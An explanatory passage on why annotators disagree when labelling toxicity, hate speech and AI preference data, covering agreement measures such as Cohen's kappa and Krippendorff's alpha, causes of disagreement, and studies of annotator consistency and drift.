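# Why annotators disagree about toxicity, hate speech and preference labels

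## What annotator disagreement is and how it is measured

Annotator disagreement occurs when two or more people give different labels to the same item in a dataset. An annotator, or rater, is a person who assigns labels or ratings that developers use to train or test a machine learning system. An item is whatever that person labels, such as a comment from a discussion site or a pair of chatbot answers. Basile, Fell and colleagues (2021), in *We Need to Consider Disagreement in Evaluation*, list studies that found disagreement even in a task as dry as tagging parts of speech. Disagreement is harder to ignore when annotators judge whether a comment is toxic or hateful, or which of two AI responses is better.

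How to handle a disagreement depends on its cause. If two annotators label a joke differently because one of them missed the reference, explaining it will probably resolve the disagreement. If both get the reference but only one thinks the joke is cruel, an explanation may not help, and whoever merges their labels is choosing between two moral views.

### Collecting and merging labels

*Perspectivist approaches to natural language processing* (Frenda, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual steps in annotation. A team selects the items, defines what it wants to capture, and writes a set of labels with guidelines. Several people then annotate the items. The team measures how much the annotators agree and aggregates their answers, most often into one label per item.

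Teams ask several people to label each item because any one of them may make a mistake. According to Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements*, teams usually assume that every comment has one correct label and that a majority vote will find it. Arhin, Baldini and colleagues (2021), in *Ground-Truth, Whose Truth?*, give the simplest case: two annotators call a text offensive, a third calls it normal, and the dataset records "offensive". Teams also have a practical reason to want a single label, since classifiers need a target to learn and tests need correct answers to score against. Of the ten researchers interviewed for *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026), three believed that some of their items were truly ambiguous but still needed a single label for the next stage of their work.

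Majority voting discards information, since a two-to-one split and a unanimous vote produce the same label. It can also give a few annotators a lot of influence. In HateXplain, a dataset with three annotators per text, Arhin and colleagues found that one of the 253 annotators had contributed to about 28% of the final labels. The Jigsaw dataset of online comments preserves more of the disagreement by labeling each comment with the share of annotators who called it toxic, so four votes out of five become a score of 0.8.

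Statisticians have a more elaborate alternative to voting, which dates back to Dawid and Skene (1979). Their model gives each item *i* a hidden true label *z<sub>i</sub>* and each annotator *j* a pattern of mistakes *a<sub>j</sub>*. It treats the annotator's label, *y<sub>ij</sub>*, as a draw from the probability distribution *p*(*y<sub>ij</sub>* | *z<sub>i</sub>*, *a<sub>j</sub>*). An algorithm looks for the mistake patterns that make the observed labels most probable and infers the true labels in the process. Careful annotators therefore count for more than careless ones. But Xu and Jurgens (2026) observe in *Beyond Consensus* that disagreement in such a model can only mean that somebody was unreliable. Because the model assumes that each item has one true label, two people with different views of the same joke cannot both be right.

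### Four kinds of label

Toxicity is the broadest label for harmful comments. Zhang and colleagues use a common definition, under which a toxic comment is "rude, disrespectful, or otherwise likely to make someone leave a discussion". One of their examples is "She looks like a horse", an insult with no swear word.

Hate speech is narrower and usually means hostility towards people because of a group they belong to. Researchers have no agreed definition of it. Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) illustrate this in *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!* with the sentence "I hate boomers". Its meaning is clear, but people can dispute whether a generation is the kind of group that hate speech can target.

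An offensiveness label records whether a text offends, which could mean offending the annotator or readers in general. Someone who writes "Oh, I feel like such an asshole now. Sorry, bud" is apologising, but a reader who dislikes swearing could call the comment offensive.

A preference label is a judgement of which of two AI responses to the same prompt is better. For example, if a user asks for a letter to a landlord about a broken boiler, an annotator might choose between a three-line letter and a full-page one that includes some tenancy law. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) analyses MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 such pairs in which annotators also marked whether their choice was significantly or only slightly better.

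### Measuring agreement

The simplest measure of inter-annotator agreement is the percentage of items to which two annotators give the same label. If two annotators read the same 100 comments, each marks 30 as toxic, and their labels match on 70, their percentage agreement is 70%.

Some of that agreement would have happened anyway. If each annotator had picked 30 comments at random, both would have said "toxic" on about 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09 of the comments and "not toxic" on about 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. Chance agreement is therefore 0.58. Cohen's kappa is the share of the remaining distance, from 0.58 up to 1, that the annotators actually covered:

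kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.70 − 0.58) / 0.42 ≈ 0.29

A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. In the example, 0.29 is a fairer description than 70% because the two annotators often disagree about which comments are toxic. They both label 15 comments toxic and 55 non-toxic, but each also labels 15 comments toxic that the other labels non-toxic. If a site removed all 30 comments that the first annotator labeled toxic, the second would disagree with half of the removals.

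Krippendorff's alpha applies the same idea to disagreement. It equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, here 1 − 0.30/0.42, which is also about 0.29. Its advantage is that it works with any number of annotators and with missing data, as *Dataset for Identification of Homophobia and Transophobia in Multilingual YouTube Comments* (2021) explains. Fleiss' kappa also handles more than two annotators, and weighted kappa penalizes large differences between ratings more than small ones.

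Published scores for these tasks are often close to the one in the example. *Modeling subjectivity (by Mimicking Annotator Annotation) in toxic comment identification* (2023) lists an alpha of 0.38 for hate speech and a Fleiss' kappa of 0.25 for toxicity in tweets, and *Diverging Preferences* reports weighted kappas of 0.268 and 0.389 for two sets of preference labels. But *An Information Retrieval Approach to Building Datasets for Hate Speech Detection* (2021) cites hate speech studies with scores from 0.19 to 0.98, and notes that complicated labelling schemes tend to produce lower scores than a yes-or-no question.

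Comparing such scores across datasets is also risky because kappa depends on how common toxic comments are. Had the two annotators each marked 50 comments as toxic and still matched on 70, chance agreement would have been 0.50 and kappa 0.40, a higher score for the same raw agreement. These proportions vary widely between real datasets. By the cut-offs that Arhin and colleagues chose, 61% of HateXplain is offensive, compared with 7% of Jigsaw. There is no accepted threshold for a good score, and Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 22 published agreement measures, many of them mathematically equivalent.

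High agreement doesn't show that the labels are right, either. Two annotators who skim for swear words and mark whatever contains one as toxic will agree almost perfectly, but they will both mark the apology to "bud" and miss the remark about the horse.

### Five possible causes

The annotators in the worked example disagree on 30 comments, and kappa does not show why. Each disagreement could have any of five causes, sometimes several at once.

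Annotators have a difference of information when they know or believe different facts about the item, its author or its setting. Often this happens because nobody showed them the relevant context. Ambiguous text can have a similar effect, since two people can reasonably interpret it differently and so disagree about what the author meant. In an example from Khurana and colleagues, "I will take this b*tch out", the speaker may be talking about a dog.

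People differ in values when they agree on the facts and on what the question means, but still disagree about what is wrong, hurtful or acceptable.

Annotators differ in reading when they interpret the question or the label definition differently. For example, one annotator may take "toxic" to mean "contains abuse", while another takes it to mean "would drive me out of the conversation". Different interpretations of the comment itself are classed as differences of information.

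A difference of taste is a disagreement about style that involves no moral question, such as whether the short or the long letter to the landlord is better.

Errors are labels that do not express the annotator's own considered judgement, as when people misclick, get tired, or hunt for keywords instead of reading. Project managers can be tempted to blame disagreement on error, sometimes unfairly. Harvey and colleagues cite research on managers who responded to widespread low agreement by rejecting large numbers of annotators and refusing to pay them, when the more likely cause was unclear instructions or items that nobody could have labelled with confidence.

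### Telling information from values

The distinction between information and values has a precedent in moral philosophy. In *Facts and Values*, C. L. Stevenson (1963) described two kinds of disagreement. In disagreement in belief, two people hold beliefs that cannot both be true, as when doctors dispute the cause of an illness. In disagreement in attitude, one person favours something the other opposes and they cannot both get their way, as when two friends want to eat at different restaurants. Stevenson thought that most ethical arguments involve both.

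Stevenson also required that each party to a disagreement want to change the other's mind. Annotators rarely meet, so they don't disagree in that sense. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charles Leslie Stevenson* distinguishes having a disagreement, which is an activity, from being in a state of disagreement, which two annotators can be in without knowing of each other.

This suggests a practical test: would two annotators still disagree if they knew the same facts and read the question the same way? If not, they disagreed because they had different information or read the question differently. If they would still disagree, and neither has made a mistake, they differ in values, or in taste where nothing moral is at stake. Stevenson held that people could in principle share every belief, reason without mistakes and still have opposed attitudes. But he declined to guess how often this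 happens, because a change in belief often changes attitudes too. So someone has to give the annotators the facts and see whether their labels change.

Zhang and colleagues make a similar point in terms of noise. They write that giving raters more context, expertise and time shrinks the reducible part of the disagreement but leaves the irreducible part unchanged.

The test is harder to apply than it looks, for two reasons. The first is the wording of the question. Stevenson pointed out that people who disagree about what voters want are disagreeing in belief, even though the dispute is about attitudes. The same is true of toxicity labels under the standard definition, because annotators have to predict whether a comment would make someone leave a discussion. Two annotators could find a remark equally nasty but label it differently because they have different beliefs about how easily other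 readers are put off. Someone who saw only the labels could mistake this for a moral disagreement.

Experience is the other complication. A person who has heard a certain word shouted across a street may judge a comment more harshly than one who hasn't, and it is hard to say whether that person knows something the other doesn't or merely cares more. *The Perspectivist Paradigm Shift* (2024) treats lived experience as a legitimate source of expertise and criticises projects that dismiss it as bias. On that view, some apparent differences in values are differences in information that background text could not remove. The test still works for facts that can be written down, but it is much less clear how it would work for knowledge that comes from experience.

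### One slur, five ways to disagree

A reclaimed slur is a word that outsiders used to demean a group and that members of the group now use to express pride or solidarity. "Queer" is probably the most familiar case, and *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) cites a ranking in which it was among the LGBTQ+ slurs least likely to cause offence. Suppose one annotator labels the comment "The queers are late again, typical" as hate speech and another does not.

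Two annotators may disagree because they imagine different contexts for the same comment. One pictures a gay man teasing friends who have missed the start of a film, while the other pictures a stranger sneering at a Pride march. They might agree if they could see the author's name and the previous message.

Or both annotators know that the author is gay and among friends, but they differ in values. One thinks nobody should use a word with such a history in public because it still hurts people who come across it, while the other thinks the group has every right to use its own word.

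The two annotators could instead agree about the author and the ethics but interpret the label differently. One might apply "hate speech" to any use of a slur, whatever the intention, while the other applies it only when there is hostility.

Taste fits this example least well. An annotator who finds this sort of teasing tiresome might mark the comment down for its tone without thinking it wrongs anyone. That should not affect a hate speech label, but it could easily affect a vaguer one such as toxicity.

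Finally, one of the annotators may have been on the last page of a long batch and chosen a label hastily after seeing the word. On a second look, that annotator would have chosen a different label.

Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026), in *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, tried something close to the first step of the shared-facts test. They recruited Black, LGBTQIA+ and women annotators to label posts containing slurs against their own communities, 100 posts for each of three slurs. The annotators said whether they would want a moderation system to report each post as hate speech, once assuming its author belonged to the group and once assuming the author did not. Alpha was only 0.18 under the first assumption and 0.15 under the second.

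Fixing the author's identity did not produce agreement, even among members of the same group. The remaining disagreement cannot simply be attributed to values, because the annotators still did not know the audience, could not see the thread and often did not know what the post meant. Two of them gave opposite labels to a post about wanting "a lemonade moment" because one took it as a reference to Beyoncé and the other thought it was nonsense. Annotators could also interpret the question differently, since a person can think a post is hateful and still not want software to report it. The scores are rough because each slur had six to nine annotators, who received no training.

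### Where the published taxonomies put these causes

Several research teams have drawn up general lists of reasons why annotators disagree. Most sort the reasons by whether they arise from the annotator, the text or the task.

| Taxonomy | Its categories | Where a difference of information can fall | Where a difference of values can fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basile and colleagues | individual differences, stimulus characteristics, context | individual differences, stimulus characteristics | individual differences |
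| Zhang and colleagues | rater heterogeneity, issues with comments, unclear task descriptions, randomness | rater heterogeneity, issues with comments, unclear task descriptions | rater heterogeneity, issues with comments |
| Xu and Jurgens | data factors, task factors, annotator factors | data factors, annotator factors | annotator factors |

("Context" in the first row means the moment of labelling, including the annotator's state of mind and lapses of attention. It does not mean the conversation around a comment.)

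The toxicity taxonomy of Zhang and colleagues is the most detailed of these and shows the difficulty best. It splits gaps in an annotator's knowledge across three categories. Lacking the background to understand a comment counts as rater heterogeneity, not knowing a newly coined word counts as an issue with the comment, and not having an earlier message counts as an unclear task. Rater heterogeneity also includes differences of personal opinion and the habit of skimming for swear words, so it combines missing information, values and error in one category.

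Xu and Jurgens also distinguish systematic from random variation, which helps to separate lasting differences between people from slips. The distinction doesn't isolate differences in values, because an annotator who has never heard a slang term will misjudge it consistently.

Classifying disagreements by where they arise suits the purposes of these taxonomies. Xu and Jurgens built theirs to organise statistical models of annotators, and Harvey and colleagues' five-part scheme matches each source of trouble with a repair, such as clearer instructions or a different pool of annotators. But the categories don't show whether more facts would end a disagreement. "Subjectivity", which also appears in Sandri and colleagues' scheme for offensive language, is the least informative on this question. Harvey and colleagues define it to include an annotator's values, feelings and beliefs.

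The annotators of *ToxiREX* (2026), a dataset of toxic comments in context, reviewed and classified their disagreements. They set aside plain errors and cases where they accepted that both answers were equally correct, and called most of the rest "subjective". They usually meant that they had interpreted the comment differently, which suggests that these disagreements came from differences in information at least as much as differences in values.

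Khurana and colleagues come closest to the distinction between information and values. They call an input ambiguous when it lacks the information a reader needs to interpret it, and polyphonic when it is open to several valid perspectives even if its meaning is clear. Their example of polyphony is "I hate boomers", but even there the cause of disagreement is uncertain. An annotator who says it is not hate speech may think insulting a generation is harmless, or may be using a definition of hate speech that leaves out age.

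## The case that much disagreement is error and unstable answers

Much of the case for error rests on intra-annotator agreement, also called test-retest reliability, which measures how consistently annotators label the same comment when asked the same question again. An annotator with a settled view of a comment should give it the same label a month later. If the label changes, at least one of the two labels did not reflect a settled view, and disagreement with other annotators over that comment may have little to do with the annotators' identities or values.

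Few teams measure how often annotators give the same answer when they label an item again. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency is Key*, searched an archive of more than 80,000 papers on language technology and found 56 that reported this measure. More than half of those concerned machine translation, and only one dealt with abusive language. Harvey and colleagues found the same gap in their interviews, where some practitioners seemed unaware that the measure existed. So when a dataset has low agreement between annotators, usually nobody knows how often each would have disagreed with their own earlier answers.

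### Labels without a settled judgement

An annotator deciding whether "I hate boomers" is hate speech might know the answer but click the wrong button, which is a slip, or skim the comment and guess, which is inattention. Annotators may also put less thought into the four-hundredth comment than the tenth, or become stricter in between, which researchers call drift.

Careful annotators can give unstable answers too. An annotator who has never considered whether a generation of people can be a target of hate speech may decide on the spot, based on whatever stands out that day, and decide the opposite a week later. Psychologists call this a constructed preference. An annotator may also have no opinion and choose a label only because the form requires one. The political scientist Philip Converse called such answers "non-attitudes" in 1964.

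### Asking the same people twice

The most direct evidence on hate speech comes from Abercrombie, Hovy and Prabhakaran (2023), in *Temporal and Second Language Influence on Intra-Annotator Agreement and Stability*. They recruited 30 native German speakers who were fluent in English and asked them to label 96 short texts, half in each language, as hateful or not. The instructions were deliberately brief, with a one-sentence definition and two examples. At least two weeks later, the participants labelled the same texts again, half of them now in the other language. Each round also included four attention checks, which were items so plainly hateful that any attentive reader should label them correctly. Of the 28 people who finished both rounds, the analysis covers the 22 who passed every check.

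Two different annotators gave the same text the same label 64.2% of the time. When one annotator labelled the same text twice, the labels matched 74.5% of the time (a kappa of 0.49), so people disagreed with themselves on about a quarter of the texts. Self-agreement was slightly lower for texts repeated in the same language (72.3%) than for those that changed language (76.9%), although the researchers had expected the switch to make people less consistent. Lasting differences between people can therefore account for only the ten-point gap between self-agreement and agreement between annotators.

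Individual annotators repeated between 20.0% and 91.6% of their earlier answers. The lowest score is odd, because random labeling would match about half of the earlier answers, and this annotator had passed all the attention checks. A change in the annotator's threshold for calling a text hateful could explain it. Someone who called almost nothing hateful in the first round and almost everything hateful in the second would get a score like that and still label the blatant items correctly.

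An average of 74.5% also does not show how unsettled people were. If an annotator calls a text hateful with probability *p* each time, independently, the two labels match with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². This equals 0.745 when *p* = 0.85, so the average could come from people who lean clearly one way on every text and occasionally depart from it. But an annotator who was certain about half the texts and labelled the rest at random, having no view on them, would match 75% of the time.

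Abercrombie and colleagues cite much higher self-agreement, a kappa of 0.89, for experts who labelled abusive language twice under closer supervision. If training can raise self-agreement that far, much of the crowdworkers' instability was avoidable, and "error" seems a fair name for it. But the comparison is loose, because the experts labelled different texts and a trained annotator may be repeating a rule rather than a personal judgement. Most published repeat checks also take place within a single session, when people may remember what they chose.

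Less contentious tasks can give steadier answers. An annotator who sorted news articles by topic twice for *LLM Teacher-Student Framework for Text Classification With No Manually Annotated Data* (2024) had an alpha of about 0.80 between the two passes. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people compared pairs of AI responses on five-point scales and saw some pairs again after a substantial delay, in reverse order. Their ratings changed by only 0.21 to 0.33 points on average.

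Answers can also be unstable when a task isn't about morality. In *Consistency is Key*, 16 American crowdworkers labelled 50 texts in each of four tasks, then labelled them again two weeks later. Two tasks were social (spotting offensive language and judging sentiment) and two were linguistic (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a word refers to something). Self-agreement was 74.4% for offensive language and 72.6% for whether one sentence follows from another. Across all four tasks, self-agreement averaged 74.2%, compared with 66.7% agreement between annotators. The team chose texts that had divided the original annotators, so these figures would probably be higher for a whole dataset. Each annotator's self-agreement was between 67.5% and 81.5%, so removing the least consistent ones would not have helped much.

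### A grid for sorting disagreements

The same team hoped that combining the two kinds of agreement would reveal why people disagree. If annotators contradict each other but each gives the same answers when asked again, they probably hold different views. If they also contradict themselves, the item is probably ambiguous or difficult, or the work is poor. The table shows the share of the 200 items that fell into each combination.

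| | Low agreement between annotators | High agreement between annotators |
|---|---|---|
| **High agreement with oneself** | varied perspectives (14.5%) | straightforward items (40.0%) |
| **Low agreement with oneself** | ambiguous or difficult items, or poor work (36.5%) | systematic errors or a change of values (9.0%) |

On about seven in ten of the items where annotators disagreed with each other, individual annotators also gave inconsistent answers when they labeled the same item again. Taken at face value, this strongly supports the case that much disagreement is error.

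The grid failed its test, however. Two postdoctoral researchers marked each item as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward, and their marks had no significant relation to where the items fell on the grid (p = 0.26). Abercrombie and colleagues conclude that their experiments did not show that the grid can separate subjectivity from ambiguity. Problems with the experts' marks may partly explain the result. Before they discussed their differences, the two experts agreed with each other at kappas of 0.47 for one task and between 0.02 and 0.26 for the others, so even a sound grid might have failed the test. Either way, low self-agreement on an item doesn't show what is wrong with it.

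### Slips and inattention

Slips are the easiest of these errors to confirm, because the person who made one will usually admit it. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) had four annotators label 500 sentence pairs by whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it, or did neither, and write a one-line explanation for each label. At least a month later, the annotators read all the explanations, including their own, without names attached and judged whether each made sense.

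On a second look, the annotators no longer stood by about 11% of their own labels. One had decided that a text about newspaper inserts costing "5 or 6 cents" implied a price of up to five dollars, but later rejected that reasoning. When the researchers removed the rejected labels, agreement (measured by alpha) rose from 0.35 to 0.50. Not all of that rise reflects mistakes, since the annotators were also reading their colleagues' explanations and may have been persuaded by them. Some disagreement also remained, with an average of 1.5 different labels per item.

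Pure misclicks seem to be rarer. In the second experiment in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), people chose which of two patients should receive a kidney, and a pop-up then asked them to confirm the choice. They went back in fewer than 2% of cases.

Inattention is harder to measure. Researchers usually screen for it with attention checks, but in the bilingual hate speech study, agreement scores were about the same with and without the six people who failed one. These checks catch people who ignore the text, but not someone who recognises blatant hate and guesses at everything subtler.

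They also don't detect changes in an annotator's mood. One crowdworker interviewed for *How Crowd Worker Factors Influence Subjective Annotations* (2023), a study of misogynistic tweets, described being annoyed on some days at how sensitive the world has become and choosing "non-hate speech" as a result. Another had to leave the computer about every half hour during hate speech tasks because the material was exhausting.

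### Drift over a long task

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, tracked agreement among three students, all native speakers of Setswana, as they labelled about 3,500 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or impossible to judge. After a short training round, the students worked through seven batches of 500. Their agreement, measured with a version of kappa that does not depend on how common each label is, fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. More than half of the fall came between the fourth batch and the fifth.

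Harder tweets were apparently not the reason, since agreement barely varied with a tweet's length or with how clearly a language detector recognised it as Setswana. But two of the three students increasingly gave the same label many times in a row, which the researchers call "autopilot". All three also sped up, from about 20 seconds a tweet to under 9, though they hadn't labelled the tweets they disagreed on any faster than the rest.

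Timing was the best predictor of agreement. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labelled within the same minute and 0.65 for those whose first and last labels were more than a day apart. The gaps grew as coursework deadlines approached, and in the last batch they averaged more than 20 days. Abdulmumin and colleagues think that people who work at the same moment have similar levels of energy and a similar sense of where the boundaries lie.

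Another possible explanation is that the students discussed their labels. Three students who label the same tweet within the same minute may well be sitting in the same room, where they could talk even though the software hid their labels from each other. The near-perfect agreement in the early batches might then be the anomaly, and the later scores might be closer to what three people produce independently. The study cannot settle this because the students never relabelled the tweets, but it is still good evidence that agreement can change a great deal during a project for reasons unrelated to the texts or the annotators' values. By far the most common confusion was between negative and neutral, which the researchers attributed to the indirect and ironic style of Setswana political commentary. Better scheduling would probably not remove that part of the disagreement.

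### Constructed preferences and non-attitudes

Converse found that when people were asked the same political questions again months later, their answers were only weakly related to their earlier ones. Many respondents apparently had no opinion and answered to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant. Later work on constructed preferences showed how much wording matters. For example, a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate" lead to different choices. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) review this research and argue that it applies to reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method that uses preference labels to train AI models. They accept that many labels reflect real preferences, especially where one response is clearly better. They worry about questions of value, where annotators are more likely to be forming their opinions as they label.

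*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) shows how loosely people can hold such judgements. In its experiment, fifty participants chose the better of two AI responses and then explained their choice on a new page. Four times for each participant, that page showed the rejected response as if it were the one they had chosen. Participants failed to notice 91% of these swaps. One participant chose an explanation of why Lucifer is called the morning star, but when shown the other response, which describes Lucifer as a planet, praised it as accurate.

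That is striking, but it is evidence about memory and explanation more than about the labels. Wu did not ask participants to choose again, and a person can have a sound reason for preferring one answer, forget its wording a moment later, and trust what the page shows. Some explanations also drew on the response the participant had originally chosen, so those participants had retained something of their first judgement.

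Ghafouri and colleagues looked for inconsistent ratings in two existing datasets. In PRISM, people score chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, they rate how harmful a prompt is. Both use scales that run to 100. The researchers found pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. They found that 20% of the pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent.

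Both figures are too high as measures of unstable judgement. In about half of the inconsistent PRISM pairs, the two responses differed in wording, so the annotator may have had good reason to score them differently. More than half of the PluriHarms comparisons involve prompts that the researchers thought should get different ratings, such as a milder and a more graphic request for a story about cruelty to a cat.

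The stricter tests are more informative. In PRISM, 44 cases remained in which one person gave clearly different scores to identical responses from the same model. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers classed 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. Most of the others looked like careless reading, such as a score of 47 for a chatbot that had only repeated the question.

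Of the 25 non-attitudes, 18 concerned greetings, thanks and similar small talk, and the other seven concerned factual questions. This is partly a result of the method, since the researchers used the label when they could not imagine anyone having a stable preference about the content. None of the four cases that touched on moral or political values was a non-attitude. For example, one person rated an AI's neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model 87 and 54 on different occasions, perhaps because they found it balanced on one day and evasive on another. The evidence that people have no opinion at all is therefore strongest for small talk and factual questions, where it matters least. The researchers also examined only inconsistent cases, so their results can't show how common non-attitudes are.

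PluriHarms included three pairs of prompts that asked for much the same thing in different words, and 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while "ignoring alarms", and 0 to a request for a plan to raise its power while suppressing automatic shutdown. But annotators on average also rated the second request 15 points lower. Random variation would have roughly cancelled out in the average, so many annotators were probably responding to the same difference in wording, perhaps because the first version sounded more reckless.

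### Removing the inconsistent annotators

The paper's best-known result is that filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority verdict on whether a prompt is harmful for 18.6% of prompts in PluriHarms. It depends on a different measure of inconsistency, which uses no repeated items. Ghafouri and colleagues had three AI models sort the prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy, and then calculated for each annotator and theme:

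inconsistency ratio = variance of the annotator's ratings within the theme / average variance of equally large random groups of that annotator's ratings

A ratio near 1 means that an annotator's ratings within a theme are as scattered as a random selection of their ratings. Most annotators had ratios below 1, so their ratings had some structure. The researchers then compared the half with lower ratios to the half with higher ratios.

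The ratio can mislead because prompts on the same theme vary widely in severity. Suppose an annotator rates five prompts about self-harm at 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 because they run from a safety question to a request for instructions. The variance is 800. If random groups of five ratings from the same person have an average variance of 1,000, the ratio is 0.8. Someone who gives all five prompts a 90 has a ratio of 0 and counts as perfectly consistent, although the first annotator may have read them more carefully.

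The half of annotators with low ratios also rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average than the other half, and the correlation between an annotator's ratio and mean harm rating was −0.65. The researchers think this shows that inconsistency biases the data towards leniency. It could equally mean that lenient people make finer distinctions within a theme, in which case the filter removes lenient moral views along with the noise.

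Some majority labels would flip with any change of panel. In simulated panels of five, the majority label changed for 17 prompts when only the low-ratio half voted, and for 11 when only the high-ratio half did. There was no randomly chosen half for comparison. The 18.6% figure therefore shows that the choice of annotators can change many verdicts, but not that the discarded ratings were errors.

### Careful people change their answers too

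People can be inconsistent without being careless. The kidney experiments help show this because participants had all the relevant facts on the screen and saw the same facts each time. Boerstler and colleagues asked people to make 60 kidney choices in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. They repeated six of the choices many times with the layout shuffled. The main analysis covers 52 people.

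When one patient had the stronger claim by almost everyone's standards, people repeated their usual choice more than 99% of the time. On three dilemmas that divided the group, they did so between 86% and 88% of the time. The same people answered both kinds of question in the same sessions, so general inattention is a poor explanation for the difference. They also took longer when they departed from their usual choice, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on one of the dilemmas, whereas careless answers would more likely have been quick.

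The researchers then estimated how much weight each person gave to features such as years of life gained or time on the waiting list, and used the weights to score both patients. People's answers were less stable when the two scores were close (the correlation between the gap and stability was 0.43). When one patient has the greater need and the other would benefit more, someone who cares about both need and benefit will sometimes change their answer without having been careless either time.

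A larger study found both patterns. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, analysed 404 people who had passed attention checks in at least three sessions. On average they changed their answers to repeated kidney dilemmas between 6% and 20% of the time, and more often when the case involved more trade-offs. About a third were stable throughout and relied increasingly on the feature they cared about most. They may have been settling on a considered view, or tired and looking for a shortcut. Another large group kept changing both their answers and the weight they gave each feature, which looks more like noise. Keswani and colleagues point out that choices alone cannot show which explanation is right, because nobody recorded why people changed their minds.

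Hate speech labels show a similar pattern. In the bilingual study, the texts on which annotators disagreed with each other tended to be those on which they also disagreed with their own earlier labels (a correlation of 0.62). Hard texts would produce that result, but so would careless reading, since even a hurried annotator can recognise an obvious slur. The correlation alone isn't enough to distinguish these explanations. But a person who believes that gay people have every right to use "queer", and also that the word hurts some of those who overhear it, might label the same joke differently on two days. Neither label would be a mistake, and recording only one would hide the conflict between the person's beliefs.

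Stable answers also need careful interpretation. Ghafouri and colleagues note that an annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will pass any consistency test, and so will one who always takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". The two will keep disagreeing about the same responses no matter how often they rate them.

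## The case that texts and instructions leave too much open

Annotators who are careful, give the same answers every time and share all their values can still disagree, because the text or the instructions can be read in more than one way. If one annotator always reads "Great parking, mate" as praise and another always reads it as sarcasm, they will probably label it differently. Two annotators who both read it as sarcasm can still disagree if only one of them thinks "toxic" covers something so mild.

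The first pair disagree about what the text means, and the second pair disagree about what the label means. Many labelling tasks leave both unclear. They show annotators a sentence without the conversation it came from and ask whether a label with no agreed definition applies, yes or no. If annotators fill these gaps differently, low agreement is largely a fault in the task, and better texts and instructions should remove much of the disagreement.

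### What the text means

A sentence can be ambiguous purely because of its grammar. Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, give the example "There is a bird in a cage that can talk", where "that can talk" could describe the bird or the cage, though common sense tells readers it is the bird. In toxicity labelling, annotators are more often unsure what the writer was doing with the words, and common sense may support either answer.

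Sarcasm is the obvious case. "Great parking, mate" is praise under a photo of a car squeezed into a tiny space, and an insult under a photo of one straddling two. Seeing the surroundings doesn't always help, though. The annotators of *ToxiREX* read each Reddit comment in its thread. Even where all three found a toxic implication, their agreement on whether it was sarcastic averaged a kappa of only 0.19 across six languages. (Each language had between 19 and 62 such comments, so the figure is rough.)

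Reported speech also leaves it unclear whose opinion a text expresses. Someone who writes "My uncle says vegetarians are weaklings" may be complaining about the uncle, or may agree with him and be letting him take the blame.

Sometimes the reader cannot tell who or what a comment refers to. "Send them all back" could be about immigrants or a batch of faulty kettles. In *ToxiREX*, agreement on the subject of a toxic implication ranged from a kappa of 0.03 in Turkish to 0.81 in Dutch. Some of this disagreement was only apparent, because a comment can have several implications and each annotator chose one to record. For a comment about an earthquake in Turkey, one annotator recorded harm to Muslim Turks and another recorded bad behaviour by President Erdoğan. On review, the annotators accepted that both answers were correct.

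That review covered 47 English comments. Annotators had originally given identical answers on 34% to 82% of them, depending on the question. After they corrected slips and counted compatible answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72% for every question. But the team reviewed only comments on which the annotators already agreed about toxicity, so the results show how people differ over what a comment implies, which is not quite the same as why they differ over whether it is toxic.

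Dialect can mislead a reader who takes the words at face value. Someone in Manchester might say "You jammy bugger" to congratulate a friend who has won a raffle. An American who doesn't know that "jammy" means lucky may see only the rude word. The friend would understand the comment, so the disagreement comes more from differences in what annotators know than from ambiguity in the text.

The meaning of a reclaimed slur such as "queer" depends on who is speaking and to whom. Chance and colleagues recruited in-group annotators to decide which posts to report and to describe each post, including whether it used the slur in a derogatory way and whom it targeted. Across all these questions, alpha was between 0.06 and 0.21 depending on the slur. The annotators therefore disagreed about how to interpret the posts, and some of their disagreement about reporting probably came from this.

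### Ambiguity or missing context

In most of these examples, the deciding fact exists but the annotator didn't have it. There was a photo above the parking comment and a message before the one about the kettles, and anyone from Manchester could explain "jammy". A team could in principle supply this missing context, and several experiments have tried to.

Other texts stay ambiguous even when the reader has all the context. For example, someone might write "Well, aren't you brave" to a friend with a new haircut. The writer may have meant it as both a joke and an insult, or may have chosen words that could pass as a joke if the friend took offence. The rest of the thread might not show what the writer meant. Asking the writer might not help either, because someone who meant an insult has a reason to deny it. A team can only record both interpretations of such a text or adopt a rule for choosing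 one.

### Toxicity in short recordings

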